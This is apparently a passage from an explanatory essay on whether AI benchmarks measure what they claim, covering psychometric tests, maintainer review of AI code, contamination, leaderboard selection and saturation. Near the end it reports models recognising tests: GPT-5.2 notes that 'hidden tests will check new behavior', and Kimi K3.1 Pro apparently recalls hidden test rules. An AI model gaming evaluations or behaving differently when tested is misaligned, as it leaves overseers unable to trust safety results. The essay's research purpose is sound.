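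The same problem can arise between two AI models. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Training a model to score 20 points higher on the law questions raises its overall score by about 2.5 points, while the same improvement in chemistry adds about 0.4. Law adds more because it has more questions, so it would be odd to conclude that the model trained on law is more intelligent.

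### What happened with personality tests

Nobody can observe ξ directly, so researchers look at how answers to different items correlate in each group. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They first gave the models a questionnaire that about a million people had answered online. It contains pairs of opposite statements, such as one about being extraverted and one about being introverted. People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, but the models often agreed with both. On a five-point scale, the average bias towards agreement was close to zero for people, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's bias was larger than 89% of people's, which is unusual but not conclusive.

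Average scores can conceal such behaviour. A program that answers 5 ("strongly agree") to everything gets 5 for extraversion on the first statement. On the second, the scorer reverses the scale and gives it 6 − 5 = 1. Its average is 3, the midpoint of the scale, and human averages also tend to fall near there. A researcher who compared only the averages could report that this program had a human-like personality.

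In a second experiment, the models answered a 60-statement questionnaire while playing many characters. People's answers to this questionnaire fall into five clusters, one for each trait in the standard theory of personality. These clusters didn't appear clearly in any model's answers, so Sühr and colleagues conclude that the models' scores can't mean what human scores mean. However, a model playing 100 characters may not be equivalent to 100 people. It is unclear what a fair comparison would be, because nobody has settled whether a model should count as one individual or as a population. The models are also three years old, and the result might differ for current ones.

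A test can also pass one kind of check and fail another. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. As in people, models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism (a correlation of 0.47). This looks like convergent validity, although with only 17 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.8.

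The researchers then had the models write reference letters for men and women and recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users. The questionnaire scores did not predict bias in either task, and the correlations were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but filled women's letters with words about warmth and generosity. A likely explanation is that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. Jung and colleagues used only one task for each quality, so other behaviour might match the questionnaires better. Still, someone who chose a model by its questionnaire score could have picked a more biased one.

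### The case for human tests

Human tests can still be useful to evaluators despite these failures. Freiesleben argues that people will interpret a word like "reasoning" as they do when talking about each other, so AI researchers should start from the human theory of reasoning and revise it where models differ. A result based on a new definition might be correct and still mislead most readers. He adds that AI researchers can give the same model dozens of tests, which psychologists can rarely do with people.

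Researchers can also adapt human tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that a test of emotional intelligence for AI could leave out awareness of one's own emotions and keep recognising and responding to other people's. Jung and colleagues recommend keeping the psychological theory, which helps testers cover every part of a quality, but replacing questionnaires with tasks close to real use.

A human exam can also be more informative when a model fails it than when it passes. If a model can't say what makes a contract binding, even with a good prompt and enough time, it is unlikely to be a safe adviser on contracts. Passing rules out only one possible reason to reject the model.

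### Automatic scoring and human review

Software provides the best outside evidence on AI capabilities, because programmers keep detailed records of their work. Many coding benchmarks score a model by running its code against a set of tests. In a real project, a model or a person submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares human-written tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its attempts, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. The four passing attempts all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes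 on average to fix a passing attempt, a third of the time the original work took.

The 38% is close to the success rate of about 50% that METR's time horizon had predicted for the model on one-hour tasks. The scale was therefore roughly accurate on new tasks from real projects when success meant passing the tests, but misleading about how often the work would be ready to use. The sample was small, and the two projects have unusually strict standards.

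A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had four actual maintainers review 296 AI-written changes from five models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers did not know which were which. Most of the AI-written changes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them had been accepted the first time. Some of the disagreement with the automatic scores therefore reflects inconsistency in the maintainers' own judgments. METR corrects for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 24% becomes 35%. After this correction, the acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below the automatic scores on average, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would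 not have been merged. The result was similar when METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

The automatic scores also did not show some differences between models. GPT-5's code passed for 61 of the 95 issues and Claude Opus 4's for 60, but maintainers found GPT-5's code considerably worse.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers often write them to check one particular solution, so they may reject a different one that works. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one of those issues.

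### From faster coding to finished software

AI-written code might save time even if it needs repairs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that tested whether AI saves developers time. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, which suggests that users' impressions are a poor substitute for measured outcomes.

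The repair times suggest how this could happen. Repairing the 15 attempts METR reviewed would have taken an average of 42 minutes each, on tasks that took about 78 minutes to do by hand. A developer who spent more than the remaining 36 minutes explaining the task, waiting for the model and reading its code would lose time.

In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial, and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both 95% intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for this reason.

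This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to one hour each. Across all ten, AI cuts the total time by 27%. If the developer withholds those three tasks because they would be painful to do without AI, the study finds no saving.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

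| Type of output | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The number of new apps also rose overall in four app marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The study was not a randomised trial, and developers may adopt tools just as they begin a busy period. However, the researchers found no such effect when they applied the method to coding tools without AI. They could judge the software's quality only indirectly.

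Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. Someone has to review the code and decide what to release, and more code can't easily replace that effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

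where A is the amount of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Raising A to 2.8 while H stays at 1 increases output by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would increase it by no more than 26%.

### A faulty scale or an obstacle elsewhere

If every developer had a tireless human expert writing code for free instead of a model, commits would probably still rise much more than releases, because the code would still need review. The gap between 180% and 30% is therefore weak evidence against a scale of coding ability, but strong evidence against using such a scale to forecast growth in companies' software output.

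The maintainers' reviews are different because human work went through the same process. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes and a little over a third of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Here the gap comes from the work itself, and the automatic score is not a valid measure of how often a model produces code that a project would accept. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't produce such code. They had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. Letting the models revise their work after a review would show how much of the gap remains when they get feedback.

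The slowdown in the first trial is harder to attribute to a cause. The trial measured developers using AI, so the slowdown could reflect flaws in the code, the developers' inexperience with the tools, or the time it takes to explain a familiar project to an assistant that is new to it. A highly skilled human assistant might also have slowed some of them down.

All these results concern models from 2025 or earlier, except for the GitHub data, which run into 2026. For more recent evidence, Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes merged into the public code of OpenAI's coding agent up to June 2026. AI models estimated that on a small but growing share of working days, a contributor's merged changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. This measure counts only work that the project accepted, but the time estimates also need validating.

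A law firm could tell the same explanations apart. If its partners reject half of the model's contracts for faults they seldom find in a junior lawyer's, the exam score overstated the model's ability to do that work. If they approve nearly all the contracts but the firm closes no more deals, the delay may come from the clients, the courts or the time the partners spend reading, which a model with a higher exam score wouldn't fix.

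## Keeping a scale valid after it is published

Law firms can keep using the bar exam because the examiners write new questions for each sitting. Most AI benchmarks, by contrast, keep the same items for years, and developers can read them, train on similar ones and choose which results to publish. A benchmark that measured a capability well when it was published may therefore measure it badly two years later.

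### Test items in the training data

*Contamination* means that a model's training data contain test items or close copies of them. It is often unintentional. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of bugs that programmers had already fixed in public projects, so training data drawn from public code will include the fixes unless the developer filters them out. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites an October 2024 survey which found that developers had reported on such overlap for only nine of 30 language models.

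Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so they look for traces of test questions in its output. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had four base models (which continue text and have not yet been trained as assistants) answer a test question and then keep writing. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a misspelling of "example", while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

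Qin and colleagues then marked every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives ERNIE's success rate on the items it did not recite.

| Benchmark | Items recited | Original score | Score with recited items marked wrong | Success on the other items |
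|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85% | 99% | 14% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80% | 91% | 17% | 86% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the items it didn't recite. It may be able to solve most of these problems without having seen them, or it may have seen the other items too. Recitation is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised the score.

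*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests the effect of deliberate contamination by comparing two copies of a small model, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks and the clean one 42.5%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, reached 61.2%. Training on much more clean data therefore raised scores more than contamination did, but the gain of about 11 points from contamination would still change the order of most leaderboards.

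Testers can also hide one option of a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 supplied the hidden option much less often for newly generated questions than for questions from existing benchmarks. Some correct guesses on the new questions may come from patterns in the options, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has seen the question before.

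### Familiar tasks with small changes

If a model has learned a particular test instead of the skill, its score should drop when the test's details change. To build the benchmark MaxxBench, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo altered 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the solutions and tests to match. Qin and colleagues ran two recent models on both versions.

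| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The drops are consistent with the models having learned the originals, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder, as Recht and colleagues concluded about their new ImageNet pictures. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test both versions on people, or on a model that could not have seen the originals.

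The evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro is more specific. Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores its tasks with hidden tests, some of which enforce rules that the instructions don't state. One task is to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale. When Qin and colleagues asked the model to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. It might have guessed them, since vocal ranges are in many textbooks. But during normal work, an automatic judge found such unstated rules in the model's output on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. In an earlier study, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker edited task files to contradict a hidden rule, and the model still followed the rule, although an explicit instruction should have overridden a guess.

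### Choosing the version that scores best

A developer can also raise its score without any test items in its training data. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

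A lead of 100 points means that A wins 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million of these contests. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models in the month before it released Llama 4, and that a developer could publish only the score of the version it liked best. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

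The best of many scores is partly luck. The team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. The team's simulation suggested a much bigger advantage from picking the best score, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it: about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

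LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks towards zero as new users vote. It adds that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, that LMArena's policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer may submit many versions. LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

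LMArena has the stronger argument about luck. Eleven points correspond to winning 52% of contests instead of 50%, and fresh votes remove even that advantage. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes a lucky score from a better version, and argues that benchmarks are partly meant for finding the best version. That is true if "best" means best liked by Arena users. Suppose the 27 versions are equally accurate but some write more warmly, and users prefer those. Picking the winner then selects for warmth, and fresh votes from the same kind of user will confirm the choice. The rating still correctly measures what these users prefer, but it becomes less informative about accuracy.

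Training can have the same effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain on the Arena itself. It does show that training can improve a model greatly on one kind of test without improving it much in general. Willison objects to withholding scores for another reason, because the public could use them to judge how well each company is doing at building models.

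### A benchmark and its replacement

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, which it had published 18 months earlier. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those without cheating, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models already scored 80.9%.

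The faulty problems also gave contaminated models an advantage. One hidden test required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 supplied it after recalling in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about what they remembered, across 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

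OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also audited this benchmark. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have weak tests that incomplete work can pass, so the faults can raise scores as well as lower them.

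### How common saturation is

A benchmark is *saturated* when the top systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and 14 properties that might affect saturation, such as age, size and language. They calculated an index for each benchmark:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the gap

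The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the paper calls high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of items with its square root. Suppose the best model scores 93% and the fifth-best 91% on 10,000 items. By the ordinary formula, the gap is about five standard errors, so the models clearly differ. With the square root, the test is treated as having only 100 items, and the index comes out at 0.76. When they used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more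 saturated than about how many are. The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near the maximum, so a benchmark on which the top five models were all stuck at 30% would count as saturated too.

Most clearly, older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so. The link with size is partly built into the index, because more items mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which suggests that expert curation helps, though the groups differed in age overall.

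In a study of 60 benchmarks, keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a substantial benefit. The result still counts against relying on secrecy alone, since developers can improve a model's performance on a type of question without seeing the test questions.

Saturation can be good news. If the best models all get perfect scores on a valid test of adding three-digit numbers, the test no longer separates them, but the task is solved and testers can move on.

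### Losing the upper bound

Saturation is more serious when a safety decision depends on showing that a system cannot do something. Suppose a company will release a model only if it can't carry out a cyberattack of difficulty 8, and its test has tasks up to difficulty 6. A model that starts to fail at difficulty 4 is probably safe by this standard. But if a model passes every task, its limit could be 7 or 12, so the test gives a lower bound on its ability but no upper bound. This happened when Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the top of METR's task suite.

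Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had reached the top of the company's tests for automating AI research, so Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace a junior colleague. They said no. The researchers knew the work well, but outsiders have less reason to trust a company's survey of its staff than a test the model has clearly failed.

When a scale is used to judge whether a model is safe, contamination is less dangerous than faulty tests. Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is, while tests that reject correct work make it look less capable and can make a dangerous model look safe. Some models also show signs of recognising tests. In its reasoning on the "edit_only" problem, GPT-5.2 wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." A model that behaves differently when it expects a test may do things in ordinary use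 that it didn't do in the test.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest protection is to keep the items secret. Builders who have to publish them can put the files behind a password or add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that developers can use to filter the files out of their training data. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the answers, and researchers found the errors in MMLU because its questions were public. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on evaluators who hide part of their process. Items also become less secret with use, since testing a company's model normally means sending them to its servers. Singh and colleagues note that developers who host their own models can collect every Arena prompt those models receive.

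Builders can instead replace old items with new ones, which AI makes cheaper to write. But the difficulty is likely to shift, as it did when Recht and colleagues changed their rule for choosing pictures.

Harder items separate the top models again for a while. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that models' scores spanned 70 percentage points on the newly written DeepSWE tasks, compared with 30 on SWE-Bench Pro. Kimi K2.6 scored 24% on DeepSWE, but by November Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 84% in Qin and colleagues' run. Harder items also reveal less about weaker models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE.

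The cost of timing people rises with the length of the tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000.

New items break the comparison with earlier results unless the builder links the versions. Exam boards do this by repeating some old questions in each new exam. Suppose the shared items have an average difficulty of 1.2 on the old scale and 0.4 when the builder fits the new version separately. If the units are the same size, the builder can align the scales by adding 0.8 to every value on the new one. A model with an ability of 2.0 on the new scale then has an ability of 2.8 on the old one.

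Shared items have to stay in use the longest, so they are the most likely to leak. If memorisation makes them look 0.5 units easier than they are, the builder will add 0.5 too much and overstate every new model's ability by that amount. The builder could spot a single leaked item because its difficulty would shift relative to the others, but comparing the items would not reveal a leak that made them all easier by the same amount.

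Unlike exam boards, AI testers can run an old model on the new version of a test, as METR did with GPT-4, and know that its ability has not changed since the first test. This works only if the developer keeps the old model available and the model solves some of the new items.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that builders decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. A builder could announce, for example, that it will stop ranking leading models once the top five are statistically tied, or after two years at the latest. Developers would lose a familiar number for their launch announcements, and researchers a continuous series of scores. Without such a rule, a benchmark can stay in use long after its faults are known. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". A retired benchmark can still be useful for comparing small models that run on a phone, as long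 as the models score well below the ceiling and haven't trained on the answers.
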